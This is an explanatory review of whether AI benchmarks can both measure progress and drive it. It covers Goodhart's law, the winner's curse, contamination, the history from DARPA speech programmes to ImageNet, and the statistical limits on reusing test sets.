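# Can a benchmark both measure AI progress and serve as the target that drives it?

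## What a benchmark is and the two uses of its score

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually accompanied by a public table comparing systems' scores. Researchers use benchmarks to find out what a system can do. They also use them to decide what to work on, because a higher score on a well-known benchmark can get a paper published, a project funded or a product noticed. Often they use the same score for both purposes. Critics hold that a score stops being good evidence of ability once people work to raise it. Defenders answer that chasing such scores has driven years of real progress. Both sides have evidence, and much of their disagreement is about what the score means.

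### The parts of a benchmark

In MNIST, a very simple benchmark from 1998, a model must name the handwritten digit in a small grayscale picture. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can justify, uses MNIST to illustrate the four parts of a benchmark. The first is the learning problem, which defines what the model must predict, here a digit from 0 to 9. The second is the dataset, which is split into training pictures, from which models learn, and a test set (or holdout), which developers use only for scoring. Each test picture with its correct answer is one item. The third is the metric, which turns answers into a score, here the share of test pictures the model labels correctly. The fourth is a public leaderboard, which ranks the models by score.

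The split matters because a model could memorise every training picture, answer perfectly on all of them, and still fail on a digit in unfamiliar handwriting. On a test set of *n* items, the error of a model *f* is

$$\hat{R}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ the correct digit, and $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Nobody cares about those particular pictures, though. The quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, the average over all the pictures that the same source could have supplied. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let a researcher treat the test error as an estimate of the expected error. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent random draws from a single source, and there must be enough of them.

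Working to raise the score makes the independence condition harder to meet, because once test results influence which model gets built, the model depends on the test. Some dependence does no serious harm, but the margin of error may widen considerably, and the benchmark then needs more items to give the same confidence.

### One number, two uses

A benchmark serves as a measure when someone takes its score as evidence of what a system can do, and as a target when people or a training procedure work to raise that score. Definitions of benchmarking tend to include both uses. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) lists "establishing baseline expectations" and "driving innovation" as goals in the same sentence. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) presents the double use as an advantage. It proposes that an organisation write a benchmark once and re-run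 it on every new model, while an industry team re-runs the same benchmark after every change to its own product to improve the product's score. The paper describes how to keep the benchmark items out of future training data as an open question.

Researchers who model atoms and molecules with machine learning are warier. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) argues that the trouble starts when a benchmark becomes the goal of method development. Funding, publication and careers then favour designs that score well, which sometimes means worse performance on the unfamiliar problems that matter more in practice.

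Developers can use the same benchmark score as a target and then as a measurement without meaning to mislead anyone. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer exam questions. Its engineers write twenty versions of the chatbot's instructions (the prompt) and try each on the same 200 questions. The versions are equally good, and each would answer 70% of fresh questions correctly. Their scores will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score around 76% on average. The engineers keep that version, which is sensible because a version that really was better would have been the most likely to score highest. The company then announces that the chatbot answers 76% of exam questions correctly. That figure is about six points too high because of chance, even though nobody cheated and no questions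 leaked.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this gap the winner's curse. They separate two questions that the announcement treats as one: which candidate looked best on this sample of questions, and how well the chosen system would do on fresh tasks, on average, if the engineers ran the whole search again and deployed whatever it returned. Without a search, the answers are the same. Their remedy is to freeze the shortlist of candidates once the search is over, then split a separate pool of questions many times, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In trials with eleven openly downloadable models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, reporting results this way could change whether a tuned prompt was judged better than the default.

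Developers can also use the score to change the system far more directly than by picking prompts. In a training environment, which is a simulated task with automatic scoring, a model learns by trial and reward. The scores repeatedly change the model, with no person reviewing them in between.

### Level, order and construct

The chatbot's 76% was wrong as an absolute figure, but it might still have been useful for choosing between chatbots. Sanmi Koyejo, a machine-learning researcher, bases an argument about benchmarks on that difference in the 2026 essay *Compass and certificate*. According to Koyejo, the question to ask of any benchmark is which property of the score survives: the level, the order or the construct. The level is the absolute score, such as 76% correct. The order is the ranking of systems that the scores produce. The construct is the ability the benchmark's makers set out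 to measure, such as reading handwriting, as distinct from the particular pictures they collected.

Any of these can fail without the others. For example, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points but their ranking barely changed.

The reverse happened in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model for school grades reached 0.19. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when analysts repeatedly redrew the test set from the evaluation data, the winning model for grades changed in more than half of the draws. First place was therefore weak evidence that a model was the best, but the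 finding that every model predicted badly did not depend on which one won.

A construct can fail while level and order both look sound, and this is the hardest failure to spot because repeating the test won't reveal it. ImageNet's official competition, in which 120 of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds, counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. If a photograph is labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model that guesses that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan is marked correct. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is marked wrong, even if the dog is sitting in a street where all of those are plausible. New photographs gathered and graded in the same way could reproduce every score exactly and still leave open whether being good at ImageNet means being good at recognising what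 is in a picture.

Psychologists have long faced this problem with intelligence tests, and Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow their answer, validity theory. In the version they adopt, validity is a property of an interpretation of a score, not of the test alone. They write this as $M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$, meaning that the measurements *M* of a set of models *F*, together with assumptions *A*, support an inference *I*. Whoever draws the inference has to state it, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

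Bigger inferences from a score need more assumptions. Inferring performance on new items from the same source requires only the three statistical conditions. Inferring performance on other benchmarks for the same task requires evidence that results carry over. A claim about the task in general requires items and a metric that represent it properly, which is the central concern of construct validity. A decision to deploy the system requires all of this, plus a metric that reflects how mistakes would harm the people who rely on it.

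Weather forecasting gives an example of an inference from a benchmark score that fails at its last step. GraphCast, a neural network, beat a leading physics-based forecasting system on several of the main metrics of a benchmark called WeatherBench. But an energy company planning its backup power needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast doesn't estimate this. The benchmark's default metrics also tend to give too little weight to errors on rare, damaging events such as storms. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the ranking supports a claim about progress in image classification, but that the error rates do not carry over to image classification in general.

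### Improving a thing and judging it

Education researchers call the two uses formative and summative evaluation. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms in a 1967 essay on evaluating school curricula, which appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). Formative evaluation takes place while a curriculum is still being developed. It addresses questions such as "does this unit take up too much teaching time?", and only the developers see the answers, which they use to improve the curriculum. Summative evaluation helps school officials decide whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify its cost, so its results go to people outside the project. The evaluator Robert Stake compared formative evaluation to a cook tasting the soup and summative evaluation to the guests tasting it.

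Clinton and Hattie (2024) argue in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven’s Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation* that the same test can serve both formative and summative purposes, because the difference lies in why its results are interpreted. They describe a national school assessment system in New Zealand that was designed for both purposes. Teachers asked for "formative assessments" but at first used the tests mainly for summative purposes.

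Scriven wanted different people to do the two kinds of evaluation. An evaluator who works inside a project and comes to share its aims easily loses the independence that a final judgement needs. Similarly, the *Strategic roadmap* recommends that the people who maintain a benchmark not be the people who develop the models.

Koyejo draws this distinction as one between a compass and a certificate. A compass guides a search, so the order of its scores has to be right, but their level can be unreliable. A certificate justifies trusting a system in use, so the level has to be meaningful. Koyejo insists that these terms describe the kind of decision a score can support, not a property of the dataset. He sorts those decisions by whether the person acting on the score is building the system or deciding from outside whether to trust it, and by whether that person takes the score as a direction or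 as an absolute level. The typical failure is what Koyejo calls migration, in which someone moves a number from one of these settings to another without gathering the evidence that the new use requires. This happened to the chatbot's 76% when it was used in the launch announcement.

This explains much of the disagreement over benchmarks. In interviews by Hardy and colleagues, which Koyejo cites, practitioners everywhere used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but people in product and policy work often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for their decisions. The consequences of error also differ. A developer who relies on a misleading score to guide development wastes a training run, whereas relying on one to approve a system can expose users to a system that isn't ready, and those users had no say in the measurement. A product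 team that distrusts a score can run a pilot first. Regulators have less room to experiment, and companies will optimise against whatever threshold a rule sets.

Koyejo also claims that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal", even a partly gamed one. Scriven would have disagreed. Clinton and Hattie collect fallacies about evaluation from his later writing, including the idea that formative evaluation can be more casual than summative evaluation. He warned that sloppy checks along the way send the whole project off course. The disagreement shrinks if we separate noise from bias. Random errors waste some effort but tend to even out, while a bias pushes every step the same way, so the error grows with each round of development. Koyejo concedes this in warning that a "magnetized compass" can send a whole field in the wrong direction. A rough signal is therefore tolerable mostly when its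 errors are random.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known reason to expect bias comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to try to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most reliably until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, later described this in a short article, *Goodhart's law*, which a blog reposted in 2018. He wrote that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

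Goodhart stated his law at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A bibliography from the bank traces the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

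Most people quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart described a tendency in a statistical relationship, and Strathern's catchier wording turns it into a rule without exceptions or degrees. For benchmarks, the relationship is between score and ability. It could weaken a little or a lot, and scores could become a less reliable guide to how able models are while still ranking them correctly. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since distinguished four mechanisms that can cause such a breakdown.

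Goodhart's observation could be the basis for a fair test because it compared measures under pressure with measures that were not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison for AI. The study divided benchmarks of similar difficulty into those that developers optimise for and those that they do not, estimated models' capabilities from each group, and compared the difference between the estimates with what a random division would give. It found no statistically significant evidence of gaming or selective reporting. This counts against the strongest reading of Strathern's sentence, but is weaker evidence against Goodhart's observation, because a comparison of averages can miss a modest effect or a large one confined to a few developers.

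### Four ways a score loses its value

Writers on benchmarks often run several different problems together under Goodhart's name. They call for different remedies.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. For example, someone posts an exam benchmark with its answer key on a forum, a developer's web crawl picks up the page, and the model later repeats answers it could not have worked out. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind would expose the problem.

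They would not expose training on the test task, which means training on material of the same kind as the test without using the test items themselves. A developer might train a model on thousands of old multiple-choice papers before testing it on a different multiple-choice exam. MNIST is designed for this kind of training, and all entrants use the same training pictures. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, choose their own training data, so one model may have had far more practice than another. Koyejo, drawing on work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, points out that this is not cheating but still distorts the ranking.

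In adaptive reuse, developers test their systems repeatedly on one test set and use earlier scores to shape each new system. The chatbot engineers would be doing this if they wrote twenty variations on their winning prompt, tested them on the same 200 questions, and kept the best again. Information about the test would reach the system through the engineers' choices, even if no question entered the training data.

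A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close together, or so near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. Progress alone can cause this, even if nobody optimises against the test. On MNIST, the best methods now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 digits, and a rival at 99.85% makes 15. Both scores may be accurate, but their order no longer shows which method is better. Close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, according to a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that Koyejo cites.

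Goodhart used the word "pressure" for everything that people do to a measure, which is too broad for benchmarks. People can choose among finished systems by their scores, train a model on similar questions, or reward it directly for its score. Each kind of pressure may damage a different part of what the score conveys, so the evidence has to show which of level, order and construct survive each kind of optimisation.

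## The historical record: what benchmarks have driven and what they have held back

Benchmarks became standard in AI because funders had stopped believing researchers' promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Others promised machine translation within a few years. None of them came close, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and one of AI's main funders, had no agreed way to tell whether the work it paid for was making progress.

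### From audit to habit

Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, published a letter attacking the field's "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" and discouraging anyone from funding them. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, follows the linguist Mark Liberman in interpreting modern benchmarking as the field's long-running response to that letter.

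In 1986, DARPA started a new speech programme during an AI winter, when funding for the field had dried up. According to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, the programme's manager, Charles Wayne, proposed to overcome distrust of the field through stricter evaluation. The US standards agency NIST prepared shared recordings, and Wayne graded projects by how well their systems recognised the speech in them. A first version of one such dataset, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It held about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences, and it already had separate training and test parts. Liberman calls this combination of a shared task, public data and automatic scoring on a held-out test the common task method, or common task framework.

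Wayne got the audit he wanted. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, whom *Datasets* quotes, wrote that funders could start paying because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and could keep paying because they saw progress over time. Church also noticed that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Liberman compared their cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. Within a single programme, a measure that funders had imposed became a target that researchers pursued voluntarily.

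The standard complaint about benchmarks also has roots in DARPA's programmes. *DARPA and Program Evaluation* (2010), a blog post by a former programme manager at the agency, describes evaluations run as community competitions, where every funded team had to attend and present its results. The post notes that some people found such evaluations rigid and thought they made progress merely incremental.

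DARPA supplied money and the authority to insist on this approach, but Bill Highleyman had already set out much of it in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition. He also mailed his data to other researchers. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online, and machine-learning researchers quickly adopted it because they could compare results on the same tasks. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, treats this collection as the start of a habit that shaped applied machine learning for decades.

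Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a different account, in which the benchmark helped cause the AI winter. It reports that DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the best AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, and that this helped drive away interest and funding for 25 years. The dates suggest that the winter came first, since funders were already reluctant in the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), a history based on interviews, archives and computational analysis, describes an influx of statistical researchers after the government stepped in. In both accounts, the new tests favoured statistics over hand-written rules, so benchmarks affected which ideas won from the beginning.

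### ImageNet and the result of 2012

ImageNet applied the same method to pictures on a far larger scale. About 49,000 people in 167 countries labelled its photographs through an online labour market, and its competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network trained on graphics processors. AlexNet's five guesses all missed the right label on 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

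*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the widely acknowledged start of the takeover by deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and counts 2013 as the first year of the new era. That year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning.

Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, that deep learning carried a stigma, and that it took a striking result on a test everybody understood to start changing minds. Without ImageNet, he says, the change might have come many years later, or not at all. If Wilson is right, ImageNet was both a target and a measure of progress. Teams competed to raise their scores on it, and those scores were still good enough evidence to persuade people who disliked the winning method.

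The ImageNet competition could rank only the methods that people entered. The Stanford statistician David Donoho points out that other designs, easier to explain and requiring much less computation, could have matched AlexNet's gain. He suggests that if someone had entered one in 2012, investment might have followed that design and led to successors based on it. His example relies partly on hindsight, since researchers showed only later that such designs could do this. Even so, it helps separate two claims that people often merge. The 2012 result was excellent evidence that AlexNet beat its rivals, but much weaker evidence that deep learning was the only approach worth pursuing.

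### Why a shared target speeds research up

Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023, published in a journal in 2024) that AI has progressed quickly in recent years more because of how its researchers work than because of any single invention. The essay is mostly in praise of competition. He names three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can re-run exactly, and setting challenges with a fixed metric and a public leaderboard. He says a field that has all three reaches "frictionless reproducibility", where a researcher can re-run another laboratory's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

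Suppose a team posts a picture classifier with its code and score. A second team downloads it, confirms the score, changes one component and runs the test again. If the score goes up, they post the new version for a third team to alter. If it goes down, they have lost only an afternoon. Nobody has to collect new pictures or persuade a reviewer that the change is elegant. Without a common test set, the second team would struggle to tell whether it had improved anything, because even a careful repeat of the original data collection, like Recht and colleagues' for ImageNet, can shift accuracy by far more than most single improvements do.

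Benchmarks let researchers copy successful methods, which matters as much as comparing them. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and over three years 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. The contest popularised matrix factorisation, a technique that describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and combines them to predict a rating. *Datasets* notes that researchers had proposed it for films as early as 1998, and for search in 1990. It spread once the leaderboard clearly showed, as earlier work had not, that it beat the usual approach of finding viewers with similar tastes.

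A single number is also understandable to people who could not follow the research. Wayne's progress charts helped win sponsors' support for the speech programme. Technology executives now tell shareholders how their models scored on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions.

Donoho supports his argument with cases where an ingredient is missing. Scientists who share data and code without a challenge have no common number to improve. Clinical researchers may share a task and their methods, but they can't share patients' records. When a contest keeps methods secret, everyone learns who won but not how, and the winner of a close contest may owe the result to luck and many arbitrary adjustments. Donoho reports that progress seems notably slower in such fields, but he bases this on his long experience, and the fields differ in many other ways. His claim is also hard to reconcile with DARPA's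 record. He says that some of the agency's challenges let entrants keep their methods confidential, yet he credits several decades of such challenges with raising face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human level. Sharing code may speed up progress a great deal without being necessary for it.

In "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", a response to Donoho's essay, Recht described machine learning as a huge parallel genetic algorithm (a search that copies, alters and selects candidate solutions) that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest. Hill climbing means taking a small step, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. It works well when small changes produce small, visible gains, but fails when nobody can score the goal or when reaching a better design requires changes that first make it worse.

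Recht (2025), in *metascience of pull requests*, writes that machine learning has "thrived" on open data, re-runnable code and competitive testing, and he complains that too few people study why this works so well. He also points out that even when a company releases a model for others to adapt, outsiders often don't know what it was trained on, which limits what they can learn from experimenting with it. The most advanced work in the field therefore lacks part of what Donoho credits for the progress of the 2010s.

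### The mistake that worked

Donoho treats competition as a sound principle that took decades to mature, whereas Hardt thinks it was unsound and succeeded anyway. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, Hardt begins by conceding most of the critics' case. He agrees that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and depend on poorly paid labour.

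Hardt notes that machine learning researchers broke the textbook rule to keep test sets locked away. They put theirs on the internet and tested on them repeatedly. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers, each of which may reflect many unreported tests. By the textbook, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Hardt calls them the mistake that made machine learning. In his view, they were reliable for ranking models, because the rankings largely carried over from one dataset to another, while the accuracy figures did not.

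Researchers can build new test sets to check whether rankings carry over, but it is harder to check whether benchmarks drove the progress. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) reasons that progress in AI is real and that climbing leaderboards has been the main way the field advances, so benchmarks must in some sense have worked. That is plausible, but a field could also advance for other reasons while its work on leaderboards contributed nothing. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks a hindsight observation more than a scientific lesson, and says the field got away without a theory of them "mostly by sheer luck". His book aims to give benchmarks a firmer foundation.

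He doubts that this luck will continue now that language model developers no longer train on shared data. By October 2026, Quanta Magazine had reported his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair.

### What one dominant score leaves out

Hardt's critics mostly accept that benchmarks delivered progress, but ask what the field gave up for it. Koch and Peterson compare AI research to a farm that grows a single crop, with high yields and little variety. They argue that AI made its most dramatic advances largely because researchers let outsiders set their agenda, but that this also led to a "monoculture" of ever-larger deep learning models. These models are hard to explain, use a lot of electricity and need data that companies often gather in ways that compromise privacy and copyright.

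*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, reports Koch and Peterson's finding that several schools of machine learning, including boosting, Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded rapidly after about 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy above all, which favour deep learning because it can reliably improve its accuracy with more data and computing. A later version of their study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that large networks are so opaque that scientists find it hard to judge them by anything except their scores, creating a feedback loop that makes the scores even more important.

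To show that benchmarks displaced anything valuable, a critic needs examples of ideas that scored badly and later turned out to matter. The disappearance of rival methods isn't enough, since they might have lost because they were worse at most of what people wanted.

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to supply them. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which describes a trait that evolves for one purpose and later proves decisive for another. For example, bones in the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Similarly, Bernhard Riemann's geometry of 1854 had no physical use until general relativity, sixty years later. An idea can be put to a second use only if it survives until then, and the paper argues that a single dominant selection rule makes survival less likely, an effect it calls the exaptation tax.

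Benchmarks put new approaches at a disadvantage because established methods come with years of tuned settings, training recipes and software. Someone with a new approach has to invent it and also rebuild much of that support before it scores respectably. Until then, its low scores discourage reviewers and funders, and students choose other topics. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the benchmark is accurate, because what a method can do today is weak evidence of what it could do after ten years of work.

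The authors don't want to abolish benchmarks. One of them, Koyejo, defends using rough scores to guide research, and another, Narayanan, co-wrote *Datasets* with two others. The authors propose that conferences accept some papers for novelty and others for performance, and that funders protect exploratory work for a limited time.

### Two cases on a second look

The paper's main example is neural networks. It says that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, support vector machines "appeared stronger on the ...", and researchers moved to them. A support vector machine separates two classes by drawing the boundary with the widest possible margin between them. Better training methods, more data and graphics processors later made neural networks the foundation of the field. The move to support vector machines was reasonable at the time, but the benchmark results were a misleading guide to which method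 would do better in the long run.

The leaderboard for MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark, survives from February 1999, and *Datasets* reproduces it. Some of its entries are below.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier | 12.0% |
| Best ordinary neural network | 1.6% |
| Basic support vector machine | 1.1% |
| Best support vector machine | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, a neural network designed for images | 0.8% |
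| Boosted LeNet-4, several such networks combined | 0.7% |

On MNIST in 1999, support vector machines beat ordinary neural networks, but a neural network designed for images matched the best of them, and a combination of such networks ranked first. The winner made about 70 mistakes on 10,000 test images, against about 80 for second place, which is too close to show which was better. Support vector machines and related methods led for a time in the early 2000s, but the 1999 results were no reason to abandon neural networks. *Datasets* says more cautiously that support vector machines were "competitive" on early digit benchmarks, and that this was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled.

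So researchers read too much into a near-tie on small pictures of digits when they took it as a guide to which method had the better future. The stigma that Wilson remembers suggests that taste and reputation also influenced them, until a benchmark ended that influence in 2012. Support vector machines, which the old tests had supposedly favoured, were then among the methods that fell behind on the new ones, so the rule did not protect the leading method.

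Neural networks had been out of favour before, too. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the networks persisted through two AI winters, in the 1970s and the late 1980s. On the paper's timeline, the benchmark era begins in 1987, so the first winter came when AI had no shared tests. Peer review and fashion could deprive an idea of support even without benchmarks.

The second case is machine translation, where statistical systems dominated for years. These systems assemble translations from patterns counted in large collections of translated text. Researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but it did not start winning until around 2014. Lotfi and colleagues grant that benchmarks did not prevent the shift to neural translation and "eventually validated it", but they argue that selection by score can hold a new approach back until the surrounding technology is mature enough for it to win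 almost at once.

The paper doesn't show how much of the seventeen-year gap was due to benchmarks. It says neural translation needed computing power, data and training methods that arrived later. Benchmarks caused little delay if a 1997 system could not have been made competitive on 1997 computers, but a good deal if more researchers working on neural translation in 2003 would have produced the missing training methods by 2008. We can't tell which is true without knowing what people who never worked on the problem would have found if they had.

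The paper's other examples are also mixed. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to spot fakes, appeared in 2014 in a paper that did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The attention mechanism, now central to language models, came out of work on machine translation. Lotfi and colleagues credit a language-research community with its own standards of evaluation, but a few paragraphs later they describe translation as a field where benchmarks had favoured the incumbent for decades. Attention then helped AlphaFold2 to predict the shapes of proteins, which Lotfi and colleagues present as a success of unplanned borrowing. Freiesleben and Zezulka count the same system's Nobel Prize as the first for benchmark-driven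 research, because the system succeeded in CASP, a protein-prediction contest that dates back to 1994. Both descriptions are fair, since the ideas came from elsewhere and the contest gave people a reason to combine them and a way to show that the combination worked.

Matrix factorisation is evidence against the paper's argument. It was an old idea of the kind that benchmarks are said to make researchers neglect, but a leaderboard led them to take it up again.

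These examples include only ideas that survived, since an idea that died for good would leave nobody to cite it. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't observe the lost ones. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite a 2020 study by Klinger and colleagues of 110,000 AI papers, which found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. This is evidence of narrowing, but the authors accept that computing costs, the role of industry and convergence on methods that work all contributed. In the available cases, benchmarks may have delayed some important ideas, but there is no clear example of one they ended permanently.

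Decades of experience gave researchers some confidence that higher scores meant more capable systems. Lotfi and colleagues' more durable argument is that nobody has earned the same confidence for safety scores. Whether an AI system is safe, or aligned with human values, depends on standards that people have yet to agree on, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird, which has the same answer no matter who is asking. If research settles early on whichever safety test becomes popular, scores could improve for years without bringing the field closer to its goal. The record of speech and image recognition can't resolve this concern, because researchers in those fields knew from the start what a correct answer looked like.

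### What history cannot separate

We cannot observe how AI would have developed over the same forty years without benchmarks. The closest substitute is to compare the field before and after 1987. Koch and Peterson describe the earlier period as having many theories but little agreement, and the later one as far more productive. But much else changed as well. Donoho estimates that the world's computing budget is perhaps 10,000 times larger than when the smartphone era began in 2007. AlexNet needed graphics processors, which engineers had built for video games, and a huge number of labelled photographs. It also arrived 25 years after DARPA's intervention. Benchmarks may have been necessary for AlexNet's success in 2012, but they were clearly not sufficient.

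Comparing tasks within AI doesn't settle it either. Campolo quotes Donoho's earlier remark that machine learning has succeeded in essentially those fields that applied the common task method systematically. The method could have caused that success, but it could equally be that people set up leaderboards for tasks that were easy to score and where small improvements were within reach, and that these tasks would have advanced quickly anyway. Recht's remark about hill climbing points towards the second explanation, though both effects are probably present.

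Even if the defenders are completely right, benchmarks may still be poor measures, because a score can guide research usefully while misdescribing the systems it ranks. This happened at the very start, with TIMIT. Many people credit Wayne's programme with setting off a revolution in speech recognition. Yet most of the 630 voices on the disc belonged to employees of Texas Instruments, 70% of the speakers were men, and only 26 were Black. Error rates on those recordings could fall every year, and reflect real advances, without showing how well a system would understand the general public. In 2020, commercial speech recognisers were still making more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones.

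## Statistical theory: what repeated use does to a test set

Statisticians can use the size of a test set and the number of systems scored on it to prove limits on how far a score may differ from its true value, and on how much that error may grow once developers learn from earlier scores. Most of these results cover only the error that comes from which items happened to be in the test set, so they don't help if the items poorly represent the ability people care about.

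### Systems chosen before anyone sees a score

Suppose a system would answer a share $p$ of all possible items correctly, and scores $\hat p$ on $n$ randomly drawn ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a large miss:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

On 10,000 items, the chance of missing by more than one point is at most 27%, and the chance of missing by more than two points is at most 0.07%. Because the chance falls so steeply, a slightly wider margin can cover a great many more systems. With $k$ systems, the chance that at least one score misses by more than $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If we set that sum equal to a risk $\delta$ that we are willing to take, and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get the guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every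 one of the $k$ scores lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 10,000 items and a 5% risk, the margin is about 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. Any two systems whose true accuracies differ by more than twice the margin will also appear in the right order.

This means a public test set can be reused almost indefinitely, provided the independence condition holds. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that competitions can break this condition. A thousand teams that each submit one finished system satisfy it, but a single team that sees its first score before submitting again may not.

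### One vote that breaks the guarantee

Suppose 1,000 systems answer a test of 10,000 yes/no items by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their scores vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An entrant who sees the scores reverses all the answers of every system that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.3% becomes 50.7%. The systems' scores now average about 50.4%. The entrant then submits one more system, which answers each item by a majority vote of the thousand.

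The tiny advantages add up in the vote. Each guesser is right on a given item with probability $\tfrac12+1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, so right votes outnumber wrong ones by $k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ on average, or about 8 votes here. The standard deviation of that lead is $\sqrt{k}$, about 32 votes. A quantity that averages a quarter of its own standard deviation is positive about 60% of the time, so the committee scores about 60%. As long as $k$ is well below $n$, the inflation is roughly

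$$\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

On fresh items the committee would be right half the time, because it has no skill at all.

| Systems scored on 10,000 items | Margin if all are chosen in advance | Inflation from the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

Only the last submission, the committee, used any scores. The guarantee still holds for the thousand guessers, but the committee was not on the list of submissions it covers. To include it, we would have to list every committee that the scores could have produced. The entrant learned one bit about each guesser (above or below half), so there are $2^{1000}$ possible committees. With that number in place of $k$, the formula gives a margin of about 19 points, wide enough to include the 10-point inflation. Much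 of the later theory relies on this way of counting. An adaptive search is safer when the feedback could have led to fewer possible submissions.

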